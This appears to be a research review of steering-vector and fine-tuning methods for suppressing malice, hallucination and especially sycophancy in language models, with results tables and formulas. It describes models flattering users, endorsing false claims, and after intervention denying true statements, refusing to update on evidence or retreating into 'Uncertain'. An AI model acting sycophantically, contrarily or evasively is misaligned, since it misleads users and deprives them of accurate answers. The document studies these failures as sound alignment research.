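Hallucination is the clearest case in which the push reversed but the trait changed little. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the push along the hallucination direction reversed at a coefficient of about 1.14. At a coefficient of 9, steering shifted the cosine by −0.0526, compared with −0.0336 for malice at a coefficient of 2. The model still scored 86.0 for hallucination, down from 99.3. It should have become cautious if the size of the shift determined the size of the effect.

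Steering did even less on Qwen3-4B. The hallucination data pushed against the hallucination direction even without steering, so there was no push toward the trait to reverse. Unsteered training nonetheless produced a hallucination score of 99.2, and steering at a coefficient of 3 lowered it only to 98.5. The direction that researchers extract for hallucination may not be the one along which these models learn to hallucinate. If so, a developer could steer hard and see a large internal shift while barely changing how the model answers questions.

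Sycophancy also fits the arithmetic badly, but in a different way. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the sycophantic examples had a cosine of −0.0013 with the sycophancy vector, so they barely pushed the model along it at the start. By the arithmetic, $D$ is about zero and unsteered training should teach no sycophancy along this axis, but the score rose from 1.6 to 94.1. Steering held the score to 37.2 at a coefficient of 2 and to 3.2 at a coefficient of 9, so the vector was an effective defense despite the near-zero initial push.

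Steering against one trait can also affect another, and the effect doesn't run equally both ways. Grant and colleagues tried the malice vector during training on sycophantic data, and the sycophancy vector during training on malicious data:

| Training data | No steering | Malice vector at 5 | Sycophancy vector at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic | 94.1 | 59.2 | not reported |
| Malicious | 91.7 | not reported | 81.4 |

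The malice vector lowered sycophancy by 35 points, while the sycophancy vector lowered malice by only 10. The two vectors have similar lengths, so a difference in steering strength doesn't explain the gap. The cosines predicted this gap before training. At a coefficient of 5, the malice vector produced a strong push away from both traits. The sycophancy vector produced a strong push away from sycophancy only, and left a push of +0.007 toward malice at the steered layer.

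The asymmetry means that the outcome depends on the data and on how the rest of the network responds to each vector, as well as on the angle between the two vectors. If steering only subtracted a vector from what the weights learn, its effect on a second trait would depend on that angle, which is the same whichever vector the developer adds. A developer who steers only against malice may also be pushing the model away from sycophancy without intending to, and a test that covers only malice would not detect this.

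### Signs of an opposite character

The strongest behavioral effect at high coefficients, apart from the fall in malice, was on the harmless habit of writing in capitals. An earlier version of the study used a coefficient of 1.5 without giving a reason. For the revision, Grant and colleagues used the share of the habit that survived to choose their main setting of 2. On their main evaluation questions, the runs with capitalized malicious answers came out as follows:

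| Coefficient | Malice | Letters in capitals | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.2 | 98.5% | 80.3 |
| 1 | 61.1 | 96.5% | 79.1 |
| 2 | 32.5 | 57.9% | 82.6 |
| 3 | 18.4 | 11.5% | 86.8 |
| 6 | 4.3 | 4.1% | 90.5 |
| 9 | 1.4 | 11.0% | 89.3 |

The coefficients that nearly eliminate malice also nearly eliminate the capitals. This suggests that malice scores may be low because the model learns little from the examples at high coefficients, rather than because training has made it virtuous. This can't fully explain the low scores, since the same coefficients removed malice from a model that already had it. But it would also explain why coherence scores rise with the coefficient, as the answers return to ordinary prose.

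Steering doesn't always remove a harmless habit, either. When capitals were the unwanted trait and the model was also learning to answer in Spanish, steering with the capitals vector at a coefficient of 1 reduced the capitals score to 0.3 and left the Spanish score at 95.1. How much else the model loses evidently depends on the trait and the coefficient.

Grant and colleagues do not describe an opposite character in their results. In the sample answers they print from the steered model, the least malicious advice on conflicts between groups is to recognize power dynamics and advocate for marginalized groups. This is more political than the starting model's step-by-step advice on mediation, but it is a normal answer with a coherence score of 93, and it contains no refusal or lecture. The most malicious advice is to target the most vulnerable group first. The milder reply is much closer to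 the starting model's answer than to the most malicious one.

This is weak evidence that strong steering is safe, though. The paper prints answers only from coefficients of 2, where the model is still fairly malicious, and 100, where it can't write. A preachy or suspicious model that still functions would most likely appear in between, around 9. The judge scored malice and coherence, and a fluent refusal or an unwanted moral lecture could do well on both. Tang and colleagues measured how often models complied with unsafe prompts, which doesn't show whether they refused harmless ones. They also stopped at a coefficient of 3, where much of the trait was still present.

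Sycophancy would be a good trait to test further. Grant and colleagues built the malice vector by comparing malicious answers with those of a plain helpful assistant, but for sycophancy the comparison prompt also told the model to do the opposite of flattering the user. Steering backwards along the sycophancy vector therefore moves the model toward behavior that was in the extraction data. If steering can train a model into the opposite of a trait, this is a likely place to see it. At a coefficient of 9, the model scored 3.2 for sycophancy, still slightly above its original 1.6. That score doesn't measure whether the model had also begun to contradict users who were right.

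## The view that steering also suppresses good behavior that resembles the trait

On this view, a sycophancy direction includes some of what all agreement has in common, whether the model is endorsing a user's bad business plan or confirming that the Earth is round. Steering against the direction therefore also suppresses agreement with users who are right, which can make the model seem contrarian.

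This explanation calls for a different remedy from the previous one. A developer who has trained a model past neutral can use a smaller coefficient. But if the vector mixes good and bad behavior, a smaller coefficient reduces both the benefit and the harm of steering, so the developer needs a better vector.

### Three explanations for a drop in sycophancy

The main evidence comes from Buchan's dual-stance study, which steered at inference time. Buchan considers three hypotheses for why a steered model might agree less often with users' opinions. If the direction is specific to sycophancy, the model should agree with true statements as often as before. If steering pushes the model uniformly from "yes" to "no", both kinds of agreement should fall equally. If the effect is non-specific but structured, both should fall, but by different amounts.

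To tell these apart, Buchan wrote 25 topics as pairs of opposed statements. Thirteen were matters of opinion, such as whether cats or dogs make better pets. Six were common misconceptions, such as the idea that people use only 10% of their brains, and six were settled facts. Buchan prompted Llama-3-8B-Instruct to act as a friend in a casual conversation, presented the statement as the user's own view, and asked for a YES or NO with an explanation. Buchan gave the model each statement 20 times.

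Buchan made the steering vector from activations at layer 8, recorded just before the model began its answer. The vector is the difference between the average activations for agreeing and disagreeing answers, regardless of who is right. The persona-vector recipe instead compares answers given under different instructions.

A simple model shows why that could make it imprecise. Take the average activations during disagreement as the reference point. Let sycophantic agreement differ from it by $a + s$ and agreement with true statements by $a + f$, where $a$ is the part they share. If a fraction $p$ of the agreeing answers are sycophantic, the difference of averages is

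$$p(a + s) + (1 - p)(a + f) = a + p\,s + (1 - p)\,f$$

Subtracting this vector removes some of $a$ from every kind of agreement. Comparing sycophantic agreement with true agreement would give $(a + s) - (a + f) = s - f$, because the shared part $a$ cancels.

### What steering did to true and sycophantic agreement

On seven topics, the model without steering agreed with both sides more than 60% of the time, which Buchan counts as sycophantic. Its average agreement on these topics was 93%, and steering at a coefficient of 2 reduced this by 89%. Its agreement with true statements about settled facts started at 96% and fell by 14%.

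Buchan also gives a figure of 20% for the settled facts. The difference seems to come from the statement that humans and dinosaurs did not live at the same time. The model affirmed that statement only 55% of the time before steering, and the average is 96% only if that statement is excluded.

These results contradict the sycophancy-specific hypothesis, since the model became less likely to affirm that vaccines don't cause autism and that the moon landing was real. They also contradict the uniform-disagreement hypothesis. If steering had lowered the log-odds of a YES equally for all statements, a shift large enough to produce the fall in sycophantic agreement would have cut agreement with the true statements from 96% to below 20%, but that agreement stayed above 80%.

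Baselines near 100% can hide large differences in confidence. A statement that gets 20 YES answers out of 20 might have a 97% chance of a YES or a 99.99% chance. The misconceptions are less affected by this problem, because the model affirmed the correct side of those only 48% of the time on average. An equal push should have nearly eliminated that agreement, but it fell by only 20%. The third hypothesis, non-specific but structured, therefore fits best.

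The size of the steering effect on each topic was also fairly predictable. For each topic, Buchan took the lower of the two agreement rates, which is high only when the model agrees with both sides. This number correlated with the effect at 0.88, and at 0.84 on 12 new topics. One exception was whether zoos are ethical. The model agreed with each side at least 73% of the time, and Buchan predicted a drop of 72%, but the actual drop was 24%.

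The damage depended on the prompt as well. Buchan repeated part of the experiment at a coefficient of 1, using three sycophantic topics and three true statements. A neutral prompt dropped the friend persona, and another told the model to answer as an honest expert:

| Prompt | Sycophantic agreement, unsteered | Sycophantic agreement, steered | True agreement, unsteered | True agreement, steered |
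|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual friend | 93.3% | 41.1% | 100% | 96.6% |
| Neutral | 5.0% | 0% | 100% | 70.0% |
| Expert | 1.7% | 1.7% | 100% | 93.3% |

Under the neutral prompt there was almost no sycophancy left to remove, so most of what steering did was harmful. The fall from 100% to 70% is about nine answers out of 30, and those nine could all concern the same fact, so the exact size means little. Buchan interprets the result to mean that the casual setting partly protects agreement with facts. Changing the prompt worked better than steering on both measures, cutting sycophantic agreement from 93% to 5% with no measured loss on the three facts.

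### Why a one-sided test would miss the damage

Ordinary sycophancy tests count how often a model agrees with opinions or false claims, so they would not detect the loss in Buchan's steered model, which appears only when the user says something true. The model would score very well on such a test because its agreement with opinions fell sharply and it still rejected the flat Earth and the faked moon landing. It had rejected those false claims at least 94% of the time before steering, so a general push toward disagreement could raise that rate only slightly.

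The steered model affirmed less often that the Earth is round, but it didn't start affirming that the Earth is flat, which is evidence against a reversal of its beliefs. The result doesn't show whether the model had become contrarian. The prompt required a YES or NO, so a model that actively disputes true statements and one that merely hesitates to endorse them would both answer NO. Their explanations after the NO might differ, but Buchan scored only whether the model agreed.

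The opinion results are similarly ambiguous. After steering, the model mostly answered NO both to the claim that cats make better pets and to the claim that dogs do. This could be reflexive disagreement or the reasonable position that neither is better. The unsteered model also rejected both claims under the neutral prompt, which favors the second explanation.

### A distinction that steering could not use

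Buchan found that the model represents the two kinds of agreement differently, which leaves steering something to separate. For each kind, Buchan used a standard statistical method to find the ten directions along which the activations varied most. These directions define a subspace (a flat, ten-dimensional region of the full activation space). The overlap between the two subspaces was 0.153, on a scale from 0 (perpendicular) to 1 (identical). When Buchan instead split the same activations at random, the overlap averaged 0.317.

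The activations held information about which kind of agreement was coming, but the steering vector lay about equally within both subspaces. The sycophantic subspace contained 31% of its squared length and the factual subspace 33%. Buchan describes the distinction as readable but not writable, at least with this vector.

Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, found a related gap between detecting sycophancy and reducing it. They trained a simple classifier on the activations of Gemma-3-4B, and at the best layer it identified sycophantic answers with 99.6% accuracy. But when they steered along the classifier's direction, the model abandoned 41.2% of its correct answers under pressure, compared with 40.7% without steering.

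The geometry does not explain the main behavioral result. If the vector has equal access to both kinds of agreement, it is unclear why one fell by 89% and the other by 14%. Buchan suggests that the difference may develop later, as the model processes the disturbance and writes its answer. Alternatively, individual attention heads (components that move information between tokens) may carry the distinction, and adding their outputs may blur it.

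It is also unclear whether the subspaces distinguish anything more than topic. Six of the seven sycophantic topics were matters of opinion, such as pets and seasons, while the true statements all concerned settled facts, such as vaccines and evolution. Random splits can't rule out a topic effect, because they mix the topics.

Two other studies make this a serious concern. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) extracted separate vectors for giving in on facts and giving in on opinions. In Llama-3.1-8B, a close relative of Buchan's model, the two vectors were nearly unrelated, with a cosine of −0.11. In Gemma-3-12B the cosine was +0.84. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* reports that opinion agreement uses the same attention heads as factual sycophancy but writes to a perpendicular direction.

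The behavioral comparison has the same weakness. The model hardly ever endorsed false claims about settled facts, so Buchan could not measure how well steering removes that kind of sycophancy. Some of the gap between 89% and 14% may arise because opinions are easier to shift than facts.

### Is the damage small enough to accept?

Steering's benefit was about six times its damage when both are measured as rates, but its overall effect in use also depends on how often each situation comes up. Suppose that 90 of every 100 statements a model agrees with are true and the other 10 get sycophantic agreement. At Buchan's rates, steering would remove about 9 sycophantic answers and about 13 correct ones. The two losses are equal when about 86% of the agreement is appropriate. Steering could still be worthwhile above that level, because endorsing a false claim may well do more harm than failing to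 endorse a true one.

The trade-off can also be much worse. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) studied a different broad habit, changing one's answer. Qwen3-4B answered multiple-choice questions, and the user then objected without giving a reason. Lee steered the model toward keeping its original answer. The share of correct answers that the model abandoned fell from 6.1% to zero, but the share of wrong answers that it corrected also fell, from 13.8% to 1.5%, a drop of nearly 90%. Accuracy did not improve.

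In that experiment, Lee made the model give its final answer without reasoning first, which may have made the two behaviors harder to separate. In unsteered runs with room for a full reply, the model corrected 43% of its wrong answers. A classifier trained to recognize self-correction had helped predict which correct answers the model would abandon when replies were short, but it no longer did in these runs. Steering might also be more selective with full replies, but Lee did not test this on Qwen3-4B.

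General damage to the activations is an unlikely explanation for Buchan's results. On a subset of the statements, a random direction produced a gap of only 7.3% between the two kinds of agreement, compared with 74.6% for the real vector. This control may not hold for every model, since Lee found that random directions moved abandonment and correction together in Qwen3-8B.

Refusal is another possible explanation, which Buchan raises but doesn't test. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) found that sycophancy vectors tend to point away from a model's refusal direction, so steering against sycophancy may also push toward refusal. Removing the overlap from steering vectors only partly reduced such side effects. Buchan's analysis left out answers that it couldn't classify as a yes or a no, so an outright refusal would not have counted as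 disagreement. Refusal could therefore explain the result only if the push toward it made the model say NO to a true statement rather than decline to answer.

### Whether a better vector could avoid it

*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* provides the main evidence that the loss is avoidable. It treats agreement with false claims and agreement with true ones as separate behaviors and extracts a direction for each. In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the two directions were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99. By layer 25 the similarity had fallen to about 0.07, and steering in the later layers could change one behavior with little effect on the other. Llama-3.1-8B showed the same early overlap and later separation. Buchan steered at layer 8, which may be too early to change one behavior without the other.

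High cosines like 0.99 need some caution, since Lee obtained values between 0.6 and 0.9 from comparable directions after shuffling the labels. Choosing a later layer may not make steering more specific, because Buchan found that steering was also non-specific at layer 16, halfway through the model, and had almost no effect at layer 24. If the vector stops working before the two kinds of agreement separate, the developer would also have to extract a different vector.

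Most of the steering tests in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* increased sycophancy, but a developer needs to reduce it. One test reduced it, using a harder set of questions where users suggested their own answers. Sycophantic agreement fell from 49.8% to 45.3%, and genuine agreement fell from 6.2% to 6.0%. This is only weak evidence that the steering was selective, because genuine agreement had little room to fall and the reduction in sycophancy was small. Relative to their starting levels, the drops were about 9% and 3%, a less favorable ratio than Buchan's. The drop in genuine agreement was only about five answers out of 2,451, so it could easily be noise.

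Steering selected attention heads might be more precise. Genadi and colleagues reduced sycophancy further that way, although they did not test whether the model still agreed with users who were right.

Whether steering suppresses good behavior may also depend on the model. When Buchan steered Mistral-7B-Instruct, sycophantic agreement fell only from 96% to 85%, too little to usefully test what else steering would suppress. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) names collateral damage to correct reasoning as a central risk of such interventions. In the reasoning models it examined, classifiers detected sycophantic steps more reliably than correct ones, but the margin ranged from 3.1 to 13.5 percentage points, so a setting that is safe for one model may harm another. Buchan's detailed results come from one 8-billion-parameter model with reduced-precision weights, and the reduced precision may have altered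 the geometry.

### What would have to hold during training

Buchan's result carries over to preventative steering only if the vector that developers add contains the shared part, $a$. Whether it does depends on the data they extract it from. If the extraction questions mostly have users stating opinions, the flattering answers will usually agree with the user and the comparison answers usually won't, so subtraction can't separate flattery from agreement. Including many questions where the user is right would help the shared part cancel, because both sets of answers would agree with the user.

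Training must then write this loss of good behavior into the weights. The weights might compensate for a strong vector by lowering agreement in general, which would leave the model reluctant to affirm true statements once the developer removes the vector. But they might also compensate only in contexts like the training examples. And an internal shift away from agreement wouldn't necessarily make the model agree less. Grant and colleagues' steered model stayed malicious despite its internal shift away from malice.

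The training examples matter too. If the assistant in them agrees with everything, they contain no information about when agreement is appropriate. Examples in which it affirms true claims and corrects false ones would encourage the model to distinguish appropriate from inappropriate agreement, but even these might not protect it fully, because the steering vector is present while it learns from them.

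Other kinds of training show that a loss like this can become part of a model's weights. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* reports that both training-time and inference-time methods often weaken rational updating as they reduce sycophancy. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) tested models after ordinary fine-tuning on anti-sycophancy data. When the models had answered a question wrongly and the user tentatively suggested the right answer, they accepted it only 27.4 to 46.7% of the time. However, that training directly rewarded skepticism toward users, whereas preventative steering usually trains on examples of the unwanted trait.

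A direct test would fine-tune a model with the sycophancy vector, remove the vector, and then present Buchan's paired statements under both the casual and the neutral prompt. The starting model and a model trained with a random vector would serve as comparisons. If the steered model affirmed fewer true statements than either, the next step would be to repeat the training with a vector built by contrasting sycophantic agreement with true agreement. If that removed the drop but kept the protection against sycophancy, the likely cause was the part of the original vector common to both kinds of agreement.

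## Whether steering and training against sycophancy make models contrarian, stubborn or cold

Besides affirming fewer true statements, a model might respond to an intervention against sycophancy by denying true statements outright, holding on to wrong answers when shown evidence, or avoiding an answer by saying that it isn't sure. Its tone might also turn cold while its answers stay accurate. Researchers have found some evidence of denial, stubbornness and avoidance after prompting, inference-time steering, ordinary fine-tuning and direct edits to the weights. There is much less evidence on coldness. None of these experiments used preventative steering, so they show which faults to look for in a preventatively steered model but not how common those faults would be.

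### Denying true claims

A model is fully contrarian if it gives up a true answer in order to disagree. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* gives an example in which the user correctly believes that 18 − 12 is 6 and the model replies that it is 5. Buchan's steered model affirmed fewer true statements, but it only had to answer NO and didn't have to supply a false alternative.

*Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* reports the most striking contrarian replies, which came from inference-time steering. The paper examines why groups of models that talk to each other for hundreds of rounds keep returning to the same ideas. Sycophancy was one possible cause, so the experiments steered models against it. In supplementary probes at layer 20 and a strength of −10, the steered model avoided affirming elementary truths, as in the muddled reply about arithmetic quoted earlier. These illustrative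 examples show that such replies can occur but not how often. The strength of −10 can't be compared with Buchan's coefficient of 2, because the effect of a coefficient depends on the length of the vector. The steering also didn't reliably increase the range of ideas within a conversation.

Yang and colleagues saw something similar in the other direction. When they strongly added the sycophancy vector at inference time, the model heavily favored the answer "Agree", even for prompts where the sycophantic answer was to disagree. Its open-ended replies were still strongly sycophantic, so the vector did encode the trait, but it also seems to have encoded a preference for a particular word. Strongly subtracting the vector might then produce a habit of saying "no" that reflects no view about the user or the facts, which would fit the arithmetic reply.

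Some benchmarks would reward a contrarian model. *Playing Devil's Advocate*, which steers at inference time with vectors for roles such as a skeptic, measures sycophancy on philosophical questions where the user states an opinion and the model picks one of two answers. The score is

$$\log p(\text{answer matching the user}) - \log p(\text{other answer})$$

and a lower score counts as less sycophancy, however low it goes. If the users' opinions are balanced, a model that ignores them should match them about half the time. Gemma 2 27B started at 59.7% and Qwen 3 32B at 84%. Gemma therefore had only about 10 points to lose before it would start matching users less often than chance, and a further drop would look like progress.

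### Refusing to update on evidence

*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* is the most thorough test of stubbornness. The model first answers a question on its own. If it is right, a simulated user suggests a wrong answer and asks, "Are you sure?" If it is wrong, it receives a reference note that supports the right answer. This gives two rates:

$$\text{yielding} = \frac{\text{right answers abandoned under pressure}}{\text{right first answers}}$$

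$$\text{updating} = \frac{\text{wrong answers corrected after evidence}}{\text{wrong first answers}}$$

A good model has a low yielding rate and a high updating rate. In another condition, the user presents the note's content as their own belief, which tests whether the model still updates when the evidence comes from a user.

The researchers tested Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-3B, Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-8B on four datasets. TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions, PopQA covers obscure people and things, EX-FEVER has claims to judge true or false, and AQuA has math word problems. Before any intervention, the two Llama models abandoned more than 70% of their right answers on average, Gemma about 50% and Qwen 17%. All four models corrected between 54% and 64% of their wrong answers after reading a note, but the rate was 7 to 15 percentage points lower when the user claimed the same thing.

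The main intervention was direct preference optimization (DPO), a kind of fine-tuning that shows the model pairs of answers and trains it to prefer one of them. In the anti-pressure data, the preferred answer holds firm against the user. A second dataset taught the model to correct itself after evidence, and joint training used both. These are the changes for Llama-3.1, in percentage points:

| Dataset | Training | Yielding | Updating on a note | Updating on a user's claim |
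|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Anti-pressure | −26.6 | +0.1 | −3.0 |
| TruthfulQA | Joint | −20.8 | +11.9 | +11.9 |
| PopQA | Anti-pressure | −41.9 | +9.6 | +11.3 |
| PopQA | Joint | −46.9 | +13.5 | +20.1 |
| EX-FEVER | Anti-pressure | −32.9 | −53.7 | −48.9 |
| EX-FEVER | Joint | −26.4 | +0.9 | +9.7 |
| AQuA | Anti-pressure | −25.9 | −18.3 | −53.2 |
| AQuA | Joint | +11.1 | +7.3 | −0.2 |

On EX-FEVER, anti-pressure training made the model very stubborn. On a separate set of questions from the same dataset, the untrained model corrected about 80% of its wrong answers after reading a note. A fall of 53.7 points would leave it correcting only about a quarter. But on PopQA, the same kind of training improved both behaviors. One possible reason is that PopQA asks for a name that the note often contains, which makes the correction hard to miss. EX-FEVER offers only two answers, so a model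 can satisfy the anti-pressure examples by learning to repeat whatever it said first.

Anti-pressure DPO reduced yielding in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset, and in 9 of those 12 it also reduced updating. The four failures were all on Qwen3-8B, where yielding rose by 4.5 to 17.4 points. Ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred answers alone reduced yielding in 13 combinations, and in 9 of those it also reduced updating. These counts include losses of any size, so the 3-point drop on TruthfulQA counts the same as the collapse on EX-FEVER. Conversely, training Llama-3.1 only to update on AQuA made it correct 15.0 points more of its wrong answers after a note, but also abandon 11.7 points more of its right ones under pressure.

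The study's most encouraging result came from joint training, which kept most of Llama-3.1's reduction in yielding on EX-FEVER and eliminated its loss of updating. This suggests that the model became stubborn largely because the anti-pressure examples included no cases where changing its answer was correct. But even with joint training, at least one measure improved while another worsened in 7 of 16 cases with DPO and 6 of 16 with ordinary fine-tuning. Llama-3.2, the smallest model, still lost 24.3 points of updating from notes on EX-FEVER.

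In this test, the notes always support the right answer, so a model that believed every note would get a perfect updating score. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) also included false evidence in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* They gave models claims from either the user or a source the prompt described as reliable, such as an expert, a textbook or a tool result. Half of the claims were false and contradicted a right answer the model had given, while the other half corrected a wrong one.

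Claude Opus 5 adopted 21% of the user's claims and 27% of the reliable source's, while Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78% and 98%. Opus 5 looks far less sycophantic, but it must have rejected many good corrections. Half of the source's claims were right, so an overall rate of 27% means it accepted at most 54% of the right ones. By the same arithmetic, Sonnet 5 accepted at least 96% of the source's false claims. This comparison doesn't show that training against sycophancy made Opus 5 stubborn, because a model that is more confident in its first answer will also change it less often, whoever makes the claim.

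Interventions on a single model avoid that problem. Shapira and colleagues gave the frontier models system prompts against sycophancy that mentioned only the user, and steered two open models at inference time. The models became less likely to adopt the user's claims, but also less likely to adopt claims from reliable sources such as textbooks. Across models and interventions, the sizes of the two drops correlated at 0.87 for the frontier models and 0.90 for the open ones.

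### Whether yielding and updating share a mechanism

A shared mechanism inside the model would explain why yielding and updating tend to fall together. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* looked for one by ranking neurons and attention heads by how much their response to the second message shifted the model between the right and wrong answers. On TruthfulQA, the top 50 neurons for yielding and the top 50 for updating shared 32 to 45 neurons, depending on the model. For attention heads, the overlap was 26 to 35. Across all four datasets, the neuron overlap ranged from 38% to 90%, whereas two random selections would share less than 0.03%.

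However, random selection is a weak baseline. In three of the four models, the top neurons were most concentrated in the final layer, where a neuron can affect the answer regardless of why the model changes it. The overlap could therefore partly reflect neurons that help produce answers in general.

The study also computed a direction for each behavior, and the two had an average cosine of between +0.40 and +0.84, typically near +0.6. But each direction is the change in activations from having no second message to having one. Suppose that any second message causes a shift $m$, to which pressure adds $y$ and evidence adds $u$. The directions are then

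$$v_{\text{yielding}} = m + y, \qquad v_{\text{updating}} = m + u$$

If $m$, $y$ and $u$ are perpendicular and equally long, the cosine between the two directions is 0.5, even though pressure and evidence have nothing specific in common. Lee withdrew a cosine of 0.785 for a similar pair of behaviors after the shuffled-label check described earlier.

Shapira and colleagues provide stronger evidence, because they intervened on the weights. They estimated how much setting each weight to zero would suppress sycophantic answers, protected the weights that mattered most for ordinary questions and instructions, and zeroed 1,000 of the rest, about one in ten million of the eligible weights in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Both models then deferred less to users, even on a dataset and phrasings not used to select the weights. Their performance on reading, factual and coding tasks stayed close to the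 original. But they also corrected fewer of their wrong answers when a reliable source pointed to the right one, although the examples used to select the weights included no such source.

When the researchers repeated the selection using only claims from reliable sources, about a third of the 1,000 weights were the same, compared with 70 to 85% when they repeated the original selection with fresh sycophancy examples. So yielding and updating depend on some of the same weights, but the two sets of weights differ enough that an intervention might be able to separate the two behaviors.

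One way to try is to remove the overlap from each steering direction first. For yielding, this means subtracting the part that lies along the updating direction:

$$v_{\text{yielding}}^{\perp} = v_{\text{yielding}} - \text{proj}_{v_{\text{updating}}}(v_{\text{yielding}})$$

*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* tested this on TruthfulQA by steering whole layers, selected heads or selected neurons at inference time. It counted a setting as selective if yielding didn't rise and both measures of updating improved. Removing the overlap raised the number of selective settings from 5 of 36 to 10 of 36.

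The best setting for Llama-3.1 lowered yielding by 9.4 points and raised updating by 4.5 points on notes and 1.5 points on users' claims. But the test set had only 120 questions, so these changes amount to about five, three and one answers, respectively. The best setting for Gemma-3 produced larger changes on all three measures, and it used the original directions with the overlap left in. This is too little evidence to show that removing the overlap helps.

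### How reply length affects apparent stubbornness

The value of resisting pushback depends partly on how much the model can write before it settles on an answer. In the multiple-choice test described earlier, Lee also compared unsteered replies of up to 96 tokens with unsteered replies of up to 1,024.

The short limit mostly hid Qwen3-4B's ability to correct itself. On MMLU with the short limit, the model abandoned 8.4% of its right answers after the objection and corrected 12.3% of its wrong ones, which lowered its accuracy by 1.3 points. With the long limit, it abandoned 13.6% and corrected 43.2%, which raised its accuracy by 5.7 points. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, it abandoned 3.6% of its right answers with either limit, but corrected 21.3% of its wrong ones with the short limit and 49.6% with the long one.

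Lee summarizes the trade-off in an equation. If $a$ is the accuracy of the first answers, $c$ the share of wrong answers that the model corrects, and $k$ the share of right answers that it abandons, then the objection changes accuracy by

$$\Delta = (1 - a)\,c - a\,k$$

The objection helps whenever the accuracy of the model's first answers, $a$, is below $c/(c+k)$. For Qwen3-4B with long replies on MMLU, that threshold is about 76% and first answers were 66% accurate, so the objection helped.

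In the equation, a model that never changes its answer has $c = k = 0$, so $\Delta = 0$. Making Qwen3-4B completely stubborn would therefore look slightly beneficial in the 96-token test, where it would avoid a 1.3-point loss, although that loss is within the margin of error. In the 1,024-token test, it would forfeit a 5.7-point gain. A developer who tests only short replies could therefore conclude that an intervention is harmless when it would be harmful in normal use. The steering results in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* have a related weakness because they come from scoring fixed answers by their likelihood, which leaves the model no room to reason.

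Lee also tried steering Qwen3-4B to hold firm only when a classifier predicted that its first answer was right. Although the classifier was fairly good, this raised accuracy by at most 0.4 points, compared with the 6.9 points that perfect knowledge of which answers were right would have added. Being firm only when appropriate depends heavily on how well the model, or a classifier attached to it, can tell when the model is right.

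### When the user is right but offers no evidence

Training a model to reason better might give it some of that ability. The SMART method, from *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories*, searches many chains of reasoning and scores each step by how much it reduces uncertainty about the correct answer. It then uses these scores to train the model with reinforcement learning.

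The table compares SMART with other methods on the over-correction test mentioned earlier, in which a user tentatively corrects the model's wrong answers to 1,000 questions. The last column is from a separate test and shows how often Qwen2.5 answered correctly when the user's question contained a mistake.

| Method | Accepts right suggestion, LLaMA2-7B | Accepts right suggestion, Mistral-7B | Accepts right suggestion, Qwen2.5-7B | Accurate despite user's mistake, Qwen2.5-7B |
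|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt to think step by step | 75.2% | 60.9% | 73.3% | 7.5% |
| Fine-tuning on anti-sycophancy data | 35.2% | 27.4% | 46.7% | 21.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on final answers | 47.8% | 35.9% | 50.2% | 37.0% |
| SMART | 72.1% | 64.8% | 79.6% | 50.3% |

The acceptance test has no result for untreated models, so the closest substitute is the step-by-step prompt, which doesn't change the weights. With that prompt, Qwen2.5 accepted most correct suggestions but was also misled by nearly all the wrong ones, so its high acceptance rate doesn't show good judgment. Anti-sycophancy fine-tuning made it somewhat harder to mislead but much less willing to accept correct suggestions. SMART did better than fine-tuning on both measures, which is good evidence that resisting mistakes doesn't have to make a model less open to correction.

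It is less clear that a low acceptance rate is a fault here, because the user gives no reason and admits to being unsure. Shapira and colleagues argue that whether a revision is warranted depends on the support available at the time, since a baseless claim can happen to be true. By that standard, a model that declines a hesitant suggestion has done nothing wrong. Ideally, the suggestion would lead the model to reconsider the question and work out the answer itself. SMART may score well because it makes models better at reconsidering, without making them better at judging when to trust a user.

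### Retreating into uncertainty

A model can also avoid agreeing with a user by declining to take a position. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions*, looked for this using 12,165 yes/no questions drawn from Chinese web searches. They tested Qwen-Plus, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite, each with and without reasoning, and allowed only the answers Yes, No and Uncertain. To reduce sycophancy, they prompted the models not to accommodate the user's view unless the facts supported it.

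When the user was wrong and reasoning was off, this prompt changed 21.8% of DeepSeek's correct answers and 20.9% of Doubao's to "Uncertain". Qwen made far fewer of these changes, and turning reasoning on reduced them in all three models. When the researchers repeated the test ten times on 100 questions, the averages were 19.4% for DeepSeek and 26.4% for Doubao, so the effect isn't due to sampling chance.

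These figures include only the correct answers that a model lost. DeepSeek's total share of correct answers on the same questions barely changed, from 47.4% to 47.3%, because about as many other answers became correct. Liu and colleagues also asked every question without mentioning any belief, which gives a neutral baseline. The next table compares that baseline with the results under the anti-sycophancy prompt.

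| Model | Reasoning | Correct: no belief stated | Correct: user wrong | Correct: user right | Uncertain: no belief stated | Uncertain: user wrong | Uncertain: user right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Off | 53.3% | 54.4% | 55.9% | 26.2% | 19.6% | 20.3% |
| Qwen | On | 61.3% | 63.3% | 64.4% | 9.5% | 3.2% | 4.4% |
| DeepSeek | Off | 51.5% | 47.3% | 44.8% | 27.5% | 36.9% | 38.8% |
| DeepSeek | On | 56.7% | 51.6% | 57.2% | 23.3% | 25.6% | 25.4% |
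| Doubao | Off | 44.3% | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.2% | 50.0% | 47.3% |
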